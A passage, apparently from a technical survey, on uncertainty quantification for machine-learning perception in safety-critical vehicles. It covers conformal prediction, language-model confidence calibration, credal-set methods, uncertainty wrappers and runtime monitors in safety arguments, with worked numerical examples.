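The proof assumes only that the new image and the 999 calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 950 with 95% probability. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the prediction sets will then be large. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 images, the actual coverage will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

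The images are no longer exchangeable if the engineers calibrate on dry nights and the shuttle then runs in the rain. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version of conformal prediction that makes the prediction sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. This keeps the long-run coverage close to the target even when conditions change. However, the system has to receive the correct label soon after each prediction, and the misses may still come in clusters.

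Average coverage can also hide a dangerous failure even when conditions have not changed. If only 2% of scenes contain a person, sets that are right in every empty scene and wrong in every scene with a person still have 98% coverage. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate q from only the scenes that contain a person, which guarantees 95% coverage for those scenes. They can do the same for wheelchair users, but they need at least 19 examples for 95% coverage. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the method must include every label. For 99.9% coverage they need at least 999 examples, which may be hard to find for rare hazards.

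No method can guarantee useful sets with 95% coverage for each individual image without further assumptions. Manchingal and colleagues add that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. An inspector cannot tell from the set "person, dog, bin" whether the image was blurred or the training data were inadequate. Some newer versions of conformal prediction produce credal sets to address this.

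### Asking a language model how sure it is

A user can prompt a language model to give its confidence as a percentage. Developers with access to the model's internal probabilities can also read the probability it assigns to the words of an answer. Anyone else can ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the estimate, so seven matching answers out of ten give 70%. For longer answers, a program must first group those with the same meaning, then calculate the entropy of the distribution across groups to measure the uncertainty.

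Repeated sampling takes several times as much compute as a single query, and the level of agreement among the answers can be misleading. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample. A question with several correct answers can produce disagreement even if the model has learned them all.

Training a model to hold conversations tends to damage its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average calibration error of the answer probabilities rose from about 6 to 22 percentage points. One explanation is that the systems that reward answers during training favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

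The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on hard tests but underconfident on easy ones. The 11 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. When they had to guess within one year how long someone would live, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but their actual chance was under 10%.

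ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models, including several from early 2026. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five scored worse than 0.1875, which is what anyone can expect from guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence every time.

The calibration of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, varied widely by task. When it had to recognise AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). But in the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), answers it rated at 90% or more had an average confidence of about 98% and were right about 82% of the time.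 In the same tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

The gap was far larger in mathematical research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates for the 87 that turned out to be suitable averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%). The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because a list of problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated.

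Its estimates were still useful for choosing problems. It solved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, but only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would benefit from starting with the highest-rated problems but ignoring the percentages.

Even ranking answers by confidence can fail on other tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could tell which answer a teenager had written. For five of them, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or associated with wrong answers. A developer who plans to send a model's least confident answers to a human reviewer should therefore first check, on the same task, that those answers are wrong more often than the rest.

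## Neural networks that output sets of probabilities, 2021–2026

Averaging an ensemble's predictions discards the disagreement among its members. Credal methods keep it by returning a set of probability distributions for each image. The simplest way to build the set is to take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each label. Suppose three networks classify an object in the shuttle's path:

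| | Person | Dog | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second network | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third network | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Range | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |

The credal set contains every distribution whose three probabilities fall within their ranges and add up to 1. The credal wrapper, a 2025 method, builds sets this way from an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network.

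These ranges also allow probabilities that no mixture of the three networks' predictions gives, such as 0.7 for a person, 0.1 for a dog and 0.2 for a bin. A similar method, credal ensembling, includes only the mixtures. If hitting a person is assigned a loss of 100, a dog 50 and a bin 0, the expected loss from driving on is between 60 and 80 with the ranges, but between 65 and 80 with the mixtures. Walley warned that a program loses information in this way when it stores only intervals.

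Both methods depend on the networks disagreeing enough for their range of predictions to include the true probability. Suppose that the true probability of a label behaves like the prediction of one more network trained in the same way, an assumption that favors these methods. Each of the M + 1 values is then equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest, so the true probability lies outside the range of the other M with probability 2/(M + 1). That is 33% with five networks and 18% with ten. Adding networks can only widen the ranges, so their width depends partly on the engineers' computing budget.

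### Intervals, several priors and belief functions

Some networks learn the two ends of each probability range directly. Their last layer has two outputs per label, one for the lower probability and one for the upper. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues tested a version in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) in which the upper outputs are trained on all the images and the lower outputs only on the half with the largest errors. This treats the hardest training images as a guide to how badly the network might do on unfamiliar ones.

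A Bayesian neural network needs a prior for its weights and a likelihood, which is a model of how the labels arise. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, let engineers choose several of each. With four priors and two likelihoods, they train eight networks, and the credal set contains all mixtures of the eight predictions. The method assumes that a suitable prior and likelihood are among the chosen ones or their mixtures. They report that it outperforms an ensemble of Bayesian networks at predicting motion in driving scenes and modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. They recommend ordinary training when speed is the priority.

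Random-set networks output a belief function over sets of labels, as *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) explains. If such a network has three labels and puts a mass of 0.5 on "person", 0.3 on "person or dog" and 0.2 on all three, the probability of a person is between 0.5 and 1, and that of a dog is between 0 and 0.5. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an extension to language models, which predicts over sets of possible next tokens. Ordinary training labels each name a single answer, so they do not indicate how much mass the network should put on larger sets. Bengs and colleagues found the same difficulty with evidential networks.

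### Keeping every model that fits the data

A different approach keeps every model that explains the training data nearly as well as the best one does:

relative likelihood = probability of the data under the model / probability of the data under the best model

The credal set contains the predictions of all models with a relative likelihood of at least α. If a detector succeeds in nine of ten scenes, the best estimate of its success rate is 90%, and with α = 0.15 the set includes every rate from 63% to 99%. After 900 successes in 1,000 scenes, the range narrows to 88% to 92%. This method needs no prior, and in large samples setting α to about 0.15 gives a 95% confidence interval. But the 95% figure relies on a theorem whose conditions large neural networks generally do not meet.

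Nobody can search every possible setting of millions of weights. A 2025 method therefore trains an ensemble and stops training each member when it reaches a chosen relative likelihood. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues avoid the ensemble with a technique called decalibration, which needs only one trained network:

1. Choose a label and add the same constant to its logit for every training image.
2. Increase the constant until the relative likelihood falls to α, then do the same with a negative constant.
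3. For a new image, add each of the two constants to the label's logit to get its upper and lower probability.
4. Repeat for the other labels.

Suppose a network with two labels gave "person" an output of 0.9 on each of 1,000 training images, 900 of which contained a person. With α = 0.15, the constants are about +0.2 and −0.2. A new image with an output of 0.5 gets a range of 45% to 55%, and one with an output of 0.99 gets 98.8% to 99.2%.

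The constants are the same for every new image. The range would be just as narrow if the network wrongly classified a wheelchair user as a bin with an output of 0.99. Decalibration therefore can't reveal ignorance that isn't already visible in the original outputs. But it works on large models that users cannot retrain, such as CLIP, which matches images with text. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues did not have CLIP's training data, so they calculated the likelihood on other labelled images.

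Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the range depend on how much similar training data there is. They compare embeddings, the lists of numbers from which a network calculates its logits. Each training image counts as evidence between 0 and 1, depending on how close its embedding is to that of the new image. If e is the total evidence and p̂ is each label's share of it, the set contains every distribution p with

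sum over labels of p̂ × ln(p̂ / p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e

If the evidence adds up to ten images and "person" has 90% of it, α = 0.15 again gives a range of 63% to 99%. If the evidence adds up to only half an image and "person" has the same share, the range is 1% to almost 100%. The method can still fail if the network places wheelchair users close to bins, because there will be plenty of evidence for the wrong label. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method's dependence on the embeddings needs more study.

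### Measuring the size of a set

Engineers need to turn a credal set into a single number to trigger an alarm or rank images. A common choice is the range of entropy, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For the ranges in the first table, it is 1.50 − 1.16 = 0.34 bits. But this measure can miss large differences in the width of the ranges. With two labels, probability ranges of 0.5–1 and 0–1 for one label both give 1 bit, although the second is twice as wide.

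Volume is an alternative measure, but it works poorly with more than two labels, as Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier showed in 2023 in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* With two labels, volume is the length of the interval. With three, a credal set is a region of a triangle, and its volume is its area. If several networks all give "bin" a probability of 0.1 but give "person" probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, the set is a line, so its volume is zero even though the networks disagree widely. Volume is also very sensitive to small changes when there are many labels. With ten labels the space has nine dimensions, so shrinking a set by 10% in every direction reduces its volume by 61%.

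The generalised Hartley measure multiplies the mass on each set of labels by the logarithm of the number of labels in it and sums the results. For the random-set example above, this gives 0.3 × log₂ 2 + 0.2 × log₂ 3 = 0.62 bits. The number of sets doubles with each extra label, so the calculation soon becomes impractical.

The distance measure of González-García and colleagues avoids this problem because, for a set built from an ensemble, it only compares pairs of members. They tested it on 59 datasets with at most ten labels. They discarded the most uncertain cases first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all rejection rates. The distance measure scored 86.8%, the Hartley measure 87.1% and the range of entropy 79.5%. The distance measure took about 0.004 seconds per dataset to calculate, and the other two took about nine seconds each. Measures of aleatoric uncertainty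 based on entropy or distance scored higher, at 89.2%, probably because many errors come from ambiguous cases. However, one badly trained member can determine the distance measure's result.

### Comparisons with plain ensembles

One common test is to train networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and check whether their uncertainty is higher for other kinds of image. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues used photographs of house numbers as one set of unfamiliar images. All the methods below except decalibration used ten networks.

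| Method | Training time (seconds) | Prediction time (seconds) | Score on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 2,136 | 1.5 | 0.885 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 12,676 | 11.5 | 0.917 |
| Credal wrapper | 21,363 | 11.4 | 0.957 |
| Interval networks | 24,997 | 11.4 | 0.943 |
| Bayesian networks with several priors | 29,797 | 12.7 | 0.907 |

The wrapper needs hardly more computation than a plain ensemble, since it only adds the minimum and maximum. Decalibration takes about a tenth as much computation to train but is less accurate at this task, and its result depends heavily on α. The table shows the score for α = 0.95. The score falls to 0.744 with α = 0.8 and is worse than chance with α at 0.6 or less. The best score, 0.894, came with α = 1, which in theory reduces the set to a single distribution, so the set itself seems to have contributed little.

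Another method, which uses one network and no credal set, scored 0.973 on house numbers by measuring how unusual an image's embedding is. On photographs from 100 other categories, it scored 0.873, below the wrapper's 0.916. The method of Löhr and colleagues, which also uses embeddings, scored 0.980 on house numbers and 0.941 on photographs of places, while the wrapper scored 0.971 and 0.920 in the same experiment. That experiment compared their method only with other credal ones, so the improvement may come from the embeddings rather than the credal set. Löhr and colleagues also mention a more basic objection to such tests, which is that uncertainty about an image's label differs from uncertainty about whether the image is of a familiar kind.

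*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) directly compared credal methods with plain ensembles on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. A plain ensemble and a relative-likelihood ensemble were both clearly better than a single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. When the networks could refuse to answer, the single network was hard to beat, though some credal and some ordinary methods did. The results suggest that how engineers build an ensemble matters more for refusal than how they represent its uncertainty.

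Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, turned the same predictions into both a credal set and an equally weighted list and compared the two. Other comparisons often use different networks for each method, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the representation. Which representation did better depended on the measure of uncertainty, and the differences were clearer for detecting unfamiliar images than for deciding when to refuse a prediction.

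Larger gains reported for credal methods can have causes other than the use of probability sets. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tested a text classifier on restaurant reviews. One version's epistemic uncertainty correlated with its errors at 0.25, compared with 0.20 for a plain ensemble. Its aleatoric uncertainty correlated with human annotators' uncertainty at 0.74, compared with 0.35. But neither measure uses the probability intervals. The epistemic measure is the variance of several predictions, and the aleatoric measure comes from a separate output trained on the annotators' disagreement. This version was also less accurate than the ensemble (68.2% compared with 71.1%).

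### Avoiding the worst losses

Credal sets may be more useful when a few mistakes are far more harmful than the rest. Löhr and colleagues aim to reduce the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the largest losses, such as the worst 5%. Their method counts only the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold, and chooses the prediction with the smallest expected excess under the least favourable distribution in the credal set.

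They give an example without a credal set, in which the true probabilities of two labels are 80% and 20%, the loss is the usual negative logarithm, and the threshold is 0.5. The best output is then 61% and 39%. At 61%, the loss reaches the threshold of 0.5 if the likelier label is correct, so raising the output further would gain nothing and would increase the loss if the other label is correct. The 61% is deliberately lower than the true 80%, so it is not a calibrated probability, and the shuttle's software should not treat it as one in later calculations.

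The method's largest losses were no higher than the alternatives' on tissue images with five levels of artificial damage. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on the least damaged images and lower on the most damaged.

In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous squares and leads to a crash in about 27% of drives, or about 10% per square if all three are equally dangerous. A longer route is safe, but the short one has the better expected reward. Each agent must plan from a fixed record with only k observations of each hazardous square.

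An agent that maximises expected reward always takes the short route. A second agent tries to avoid the worst losses but uses the best-fitting crash probability, which is zero if the record contains no crashes. With five observations of each square, the chance of such a record is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. A third agent uses a credal set and never crashed, whatever the value of k. With a cut at α = 0.15, its credal set still allows a crash probability of up to 32% after five safe observations of a square.

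The comparison shows the danger of treating an event as impossible because it has not happened yet. A precise probability can also avoid that mistake, since a uniform prior would give a crash probability of 1/7 after five safe observations. The task can't show whether the credal agent is too cautious, because the safe route is the right choice for its aims at every value of k. An agent programmed always to take that route would have the same perfect record.

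### Is a set the more honest report?

One argument for credal sets is that they require fewer assumptions. Wang, Wang and colleagues explain that a distribution over predictions assigns a degree of plausibility to each one, while a set only separates plausible predictions from implausible ones. This argument is reasonable for ensembles, because engineers have no particular reason to consider ten randomly initialized networks equally likely to be right.

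But the width of a set also depends on choices that the evidence does not determine, such as α or the number of networks. A list of the networks' predictions is more informative than the average or the ranges, because an inspector can calculate both from the list but not the reverse. Reporting the list also avoids claiming that the truth lies inside the set.

A wide range of probabilities may seem cautious and still exclude the true one. To judge whether a method's sets can be trusted, an inspector needs to know how often they contain the true distribution, and most of these methods offer no guarantee of that.

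### When nobody can observe the true distribution

*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true distribution of labels for every input. Nobody can check this directly for a street scene, because each scene happens once and has one label. Researchers often use human votes on the label as a substitute for the true distribution. One dataset has about 51 votes for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

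Votes are an imperfect substitute. If 1% of people would call a picture a dog, there is a 60% chance that none of 51 voters will do so. Most voters may also misidentify the same blurred figure.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues tested methods on pairs of sentences for which people had voted on whether one sentence followed from the other. The wrapper and the interval networks had low coverage of the vote distributions, although they had the highest scores in the table above for detecting house numbers. A method can therefore be good at detecting unfamiliar images even if its credal sets often fail to contain the distribution they are supposed to represent.

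*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) does offer a guarantee if each training image is labelled with a whole distribution, such as the share of votes for each class. The method is conformal prediction with a different score, the distance between the network's output and the vote distribution. For a new image, it returns every distribution within the resulting cutoff distance of the network's output. If the images are exchangeable, this set contains the new image's vote distribution with at least the chosen probability. Because the guarantee covers only votes, its relevance to the shuttle depends on how good the voters' judgment is.

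Engineers who don't know whether an ensemble's credal set is valid can still use it to produce a set of labels and calibrate that set, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) does. The guarantee then applies to the label sets, not the credal set, and holds only on average. Hofman, Damke and colleagues tested four conformal methods with a 90% target on images of mouse bones. The label sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, but only 74% to 79% of images had a set that covered at least 90% of the votes.

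### What calibration tests can detect

Calibration tests need only ordinary labels. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) presents a test of whether at least one mixture of an ensemble's members is calibrated. Suppose that for every night scene, one network gives a 0.5 probability that a person is present and another gives 0.9. If 95% of the scenes contain a person, no mixture of the two can match that rate. With enough scenes, the test will reject the set as miscalibrated.

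Passing the test is much weaker evidence. If 70% of the scenes contain a person, an equal mixture of the two networks is calibrated. But half the scenes might be clear, with a true probability of 99%, and half foggy, with a true probability of 41%. Both values are outside the range from 0.5 to 0.9, so the set is wrong for every scene but still passes. The 2025 test allows the mixture to vary from one input to the next, since the truth may lie in different parts of the set. It still checks only whether some mixture is calibrated, which is true of every valid set but also of some invalid ones. The range from 0 to 1 always passes, so an inspector also has to check the size of the sets.

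### Learning from imprecise labels

Ordinary labels don't show a network how wide a credal set should be. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, address this by using credal sets as labels. If seven of ten annotators see a person, two see a dog and one sees a bin, the label becomes "at least 70% person", with the other 30% left open.

The network has two outputs for each image. One learns to minimise the loss under the least favourable distribution that the label allows, and the other under the most favourable. For this label, the ideal outputs are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 for the first and 1, 0 and 0 for the second. The predicted set contains these two distributions and all mixtures of them, so the probability of a person ranges from 70% to 100%. The width of this range now comes from the data, and training needs only one network with a second output layer.

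But the predicted set may not contain the right answer. In this example it does not even contain the annotators' distribution, because it gives "dog" a probability of at most 0.15, and two of the ten annotators chose that label. Wang and Chau prove a limit on the error of the two outputs' average. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that each label's credal set contains the true distribution, so anyone relying on the result has to justify that assumption for the annotations.

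The method also measures ambiguity in the labels, not a lack of data. The target range is the same whether ten training images or a million are labelled "at least 70% person". If the annotators agree about every training image, both outputs are trained on identical labels, so training does not teach them to differ on the wheelchair users missing from the data. Wang and Chau describe uncertainty from ambiguous labels as a complement to uncertainty from limited data, which the shuttle's engineers would still need another method to measure.

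## From a model's uncertainty to a safety claim about a learned component, 2019–2026

An uncertainty estimate makes the shuttle safer only if it changes what the shuttle does. Usually a monitor compares the detector's estimate with a threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the shuttle switches to a fallback, such as slowing down until it has a better view. The fallback prevents some of the harm that the detector's mistakes would cause. The safety claim concerns the remaining mistakes, especially those the detector makes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

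### Counting the misses that remain

Some invented numbers show how the steps fit together. Suppose the shuttle meets 0.2 pedestrians per kilometre, the detector misses 0.2% to 0.6% of them, and the monitor stays silent on 5% to 20% of those misses. Then

dangerous misses per km = encounters per km × chance of a miss × chance of silence on a miss

lowest = 0.2 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.00002

highest = 0.2 × 0.006 × 0.2 = 0.00024

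This is 20 to 240 dangerous misses per million kilometres, a twelvefold range. An engineer who used the midpoint of each range would report a single figure of 100. That figure would put the shuttle within a limit of 150, although the evidence allows a rate up to 60% above that limit.

| What the engineers establish | Dangerous misses per million km | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original ranges | 20–240 | 12 |
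| The chance of a miss is 0.4% | 40–160 | 4 |
| The chance of silence on a miss is 10% | 40–120 | 3 |

Narrowing the monitor's range helps most, because in this example a precise figure for the monitor is enough to establish that the shuttle meets the limit of 150, while a precise figure for the detector is not. The monitor's figure is also harder to get, because engineers can measure it only when the detector misses a pedestrian. To be 95% confident that the monitor is silent on at most 5% of misses, they need to see it catch about 59 misses in a row. If the detector misses 0.4% of pedestrians, collecting that many misses takes nearly 15,000 encounters, or about 74,000 km of driving.

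The fallback can also fail, and if it starts too late after 1% of the alarms on real misses, the range becomes 24 to 250. A monitor that raised an alarm all the time would catch every miss, but the shuttle would never leave its fallback, so the safety case should also state how often false alarms occur.

A dangerous miss may not lead to an accident, because the pedestrian may step back or a later image may reveal them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that probabilistic safety analysis often defines risk as expected harm. To get from misses to risk, engineers therefore also need the chance that a miss leads to a collision and the severity of the injuries. The same work classes a pedestrian's unpredictable appearance in the lane as aleatoric uncertainty. The widths of the two ranges in the example reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more testing could reduce.

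### Reliability models for the detector

The simplest estimate of the chance of a miss is the error rate on a test set, but a network can classify a test image correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) therefore combined evidence about the operating profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) with evidence about the network's robustness (how well it handles small changes to an input).

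Dong and colleagues extended this method. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in one cell should have the same correct label. For each cell they estimate how often inputs fall there in use. They also try random inputs from the cell to see how often the network gets them wrong. Then

chance of an error = sum over cells of (chance that an input falls in the cell × chance of an error there)

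They first demonstrated this on an artificial problem, in which a network classifies points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average error over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often points fell in it raised the average to 0.49%, because errors were concentrated near the border between the two classes, where points fell most often.

The network's error rate on test points was 1.80%, nearly four times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low error within cells as a sign that the network is robust. An inspector should first rule out that the error appears low because the method treats the network's most frequent label as correct in any cell without labelled data. Such a cell would count as free of errors even if the network always mistook wheelchair users for bins there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down in regions where the network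 does worse than random guessing.

Their upper confidence limit for the same example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This agrees with their formula only if the numbers they list as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the limit should be about 0.88%. The formula also assumes that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent and so largely cancel out. But if the data misrepresent how people will use the system, the estimates will be wrong in many cells at once.

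In a case study with a real wheeled robot, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training for a network that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training uses deliberately disturbed images to make a network more robust, but it lowered this network's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can make the network less reliable overall, even if it is more robust. For example, a network that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but inaccurate.

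Dong and colleagues use a fault tree to connect the error rate to the whole vehicle. Engineers start with a hazard, such as an underwater robot getting too close to a pipeline, and work backwards to the component failures that could cause it. They can then calculate how often the network may misclassify an object before the risk becomes unacceptable. Dong and colleagues advise counting only dangerous errors, such as mistaking a red light for a green one, because the reverse mainly causes delay. But they count every error in their artificial example to keep it simple.

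### Uncertainty wrappers

The monitor needs an uncertainty estimate for the current image, not an average over all images. In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), Michael Kläs and a colleague proposed a way to get one without examining the network's internals. Engineers list conditions that affect the network, such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A decision tree uses these conditions to sort images into groups with similar error rates. The engineers then count the network's errors on fresh images in each group and use an upper confidence limit on the error rate as that group's uncertainty. For example, a group of 200 images with no errors gets an uncertainty of 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. A separate check, based for instance on GPS position, estimates whether the vehicle has left the conditions the network was designed for.

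In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on series of photographs that show German traffic signs as a car approaches. They added artificial rain, haze, blur and other defects, using weather records to make the combinations realistic. The network misclassified 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over its classifications of the images seen so far in a series reduced this to 5.6% on average.

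The vote then needed its own uncertainty estimate. If three images each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. This assumes the errors are independent, but haze that obscures a sign in one image will probably obscure it in the next, so multiplying made the estimates highly overconfident. Using the highest uncertainty in the series avoided this but was usually far too cautious. Groß and colleagues instead trained a second decision tree on features of the whole series, such as the share of images that agreed with the vote.

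| Way of estimating the vote's uncertainty | Brier score (lower is better) | Part of the score due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Use the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Use the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Wrapper for the whole series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties gave a better Brier score than using the highest one, but its estimates were far more overconfident. An inspector should therefore ask for a separate measure of overconfidence.

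The new wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. If a vehicle used the vote only in those cases and its fallback in all the others, at most 0.47% of all cases would be errors without an alarm. The vote was wrong in 5.6% of cases, so the monitor would miss at most about 8.5% of the errors. But the vehicle would use its fallback in 34% of cases, which few passengers would accept.

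These limits may also be too optimistic. The calibration images came from only 392 series, and the researchers reused each series 28 times with different artificial conditions. If the confidence calculation treats those images as independent, the real confidence is below 99.9%. The researchers also left out the check for unsuitable conditions, because all their images were of the kind they had designed the network for.

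### Objects missing from the model

Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, treat such omissions as a third kind of uncertainty. They call uncertainty ontological when a model leaves out something relevant altogether, and epistemic when the engineers know about the gap. They represent all three kinds in an evidential network, a Bayesian network whose tables can assign weight to sets of possibilities, as in Dempster–Shafer theory.

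Their example is a camera system designed to recognise cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. Each column of the table shows how the system responds to one kind of object.

| System's response | Object is a car | Object is a pedestrian | Object is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 90% | 0.5% | 0% |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.5% | 90% | 0% |
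| "Car or pedestrian" | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| "None" | 4.5% | 4.5% | 70% |

The engineers do not know how the remaining cases divide between the two labels, so they record them in the "car or pedestrian" row, although the system never gives that output. The chance that the system recognises a pedestrian is therefore between 90% and 95%.

Unknown objects are only a tenth of the total, but they cause most of the "none" outputs. The chance of "none" is 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.11, and unknown objects contribute 0.07 of that, or 63%. (The last column adds up to only 90%. If the missing 10% belongs under "none", the share is 66%.)

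More test drives among cars and pedestrians would narrow the 90–95% range but would not reveal what else is on the road. To find that out, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the surroundings more thoroughly before release and continuing to observe them afterwards. Engineers can also restrict where the vehicle drives. The 10% for unknown objects is difficult to estimate, since nobody can count things they have not thought of. If it were 2%, unknown objects would cause only about 24% of the "none" outputs.

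In a related study, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) used real driving data, though with an ordinary Bayesian network. They mapped how often a system of four roof-mounted lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, missed objects around a car. They divided the surroundings into 20 by 10 metre cells and estimated the effects of occlusion, weather and reflections in each. The system missed fewer objects near the car than farther away.

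The study had around 20,000 data instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart, for about 140 cells, so many combinations of conditions within a cell must have had few examples. The estimates were simple proportions, so a combination with ten detections and no misses would get a miss rate of zero. A range based on the same counts would show how little is known about that rate.

### Updating confidence on the road

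Herd and Burton used subjective logic in 2024 to examine how much a test metric contributes to a safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends such arguments with evidence collected during operation, and tests the method in a simulation of a system that recognises traffic cones at roadworks.

In the initial test, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The usual formulas turn these counts into a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. That uncertainty depends only on the number of cones, not on whether the test images resemble real roadworks, so the researchers use their judgment to add more.

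The amount of uncertainty added matters a great deal. If we move a tenth of the belief and disbelief to uncertainty, the opinion becomes 0.86 belief, 0.04 disbelief and 0.10 uncertainty. In subjective logic, an uncertainty of 0.10 corresponds to about 18 observations, so the 2,440 test results would carry less weight than 20 video frames from the road.

During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and records a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. In this example, simply adding nine good frames and one violation to the earlier evidence would raise the belief from 0.86 to 0.87, despite the violation. The researchers therefore add a penalty that moves a share of the belief to disbelief after any violation. If that share equals the disbelief from those ten frames, 1/12, the belief falls to 0.80.

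They depart from Bayes' rule here to get a quick reaction to signs of danger. A fleet operator could, for example, add human oversight whenever disbelief passes a limit. But the resulting number is no longer a probability that an inspector can use when calculating dangerous misses.

The monitor can also raise confidence without good evidence. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, although the test had suggested it misses about 4%. Frames without cones also count as successes, so in the example above, 20 frames of empty road would raise the belief from 0.86 to 0.93. Engineers could fix both problems by changing the threshold and ignoring empty frames.

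The simulator, which provides the position of every cone, is harder to replace. A vehicle on a real road has no record of what it has missed. It can count low-confidence detections, which the researchers mention as a possible early warning, but this leaves out the mistakes that a detector makes with high confidence. To find those, engineers need another source of information, such as a second sensor or people who label a sample of the recordings.

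### Monitors that fail with the detector

A monitor with a second sensor helps only if it detects pedestrians that the main detector misses, and testing the two systems separately cannot show whether it does. If the detector misses 0.4% of pedestrians and the monitor misses 5%, both miss one pedestrian in 5,000 when their failures are independent, but one in 250 when the monitor misses everyone the detector misses.

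Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. They acknowledge that this is difficult for a self-driving car, because the surrounding systems must also detect other road users and may need machine learning for that. They suggest layering several different systems, with conventionally engineered ones as the last layers, and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined parts.

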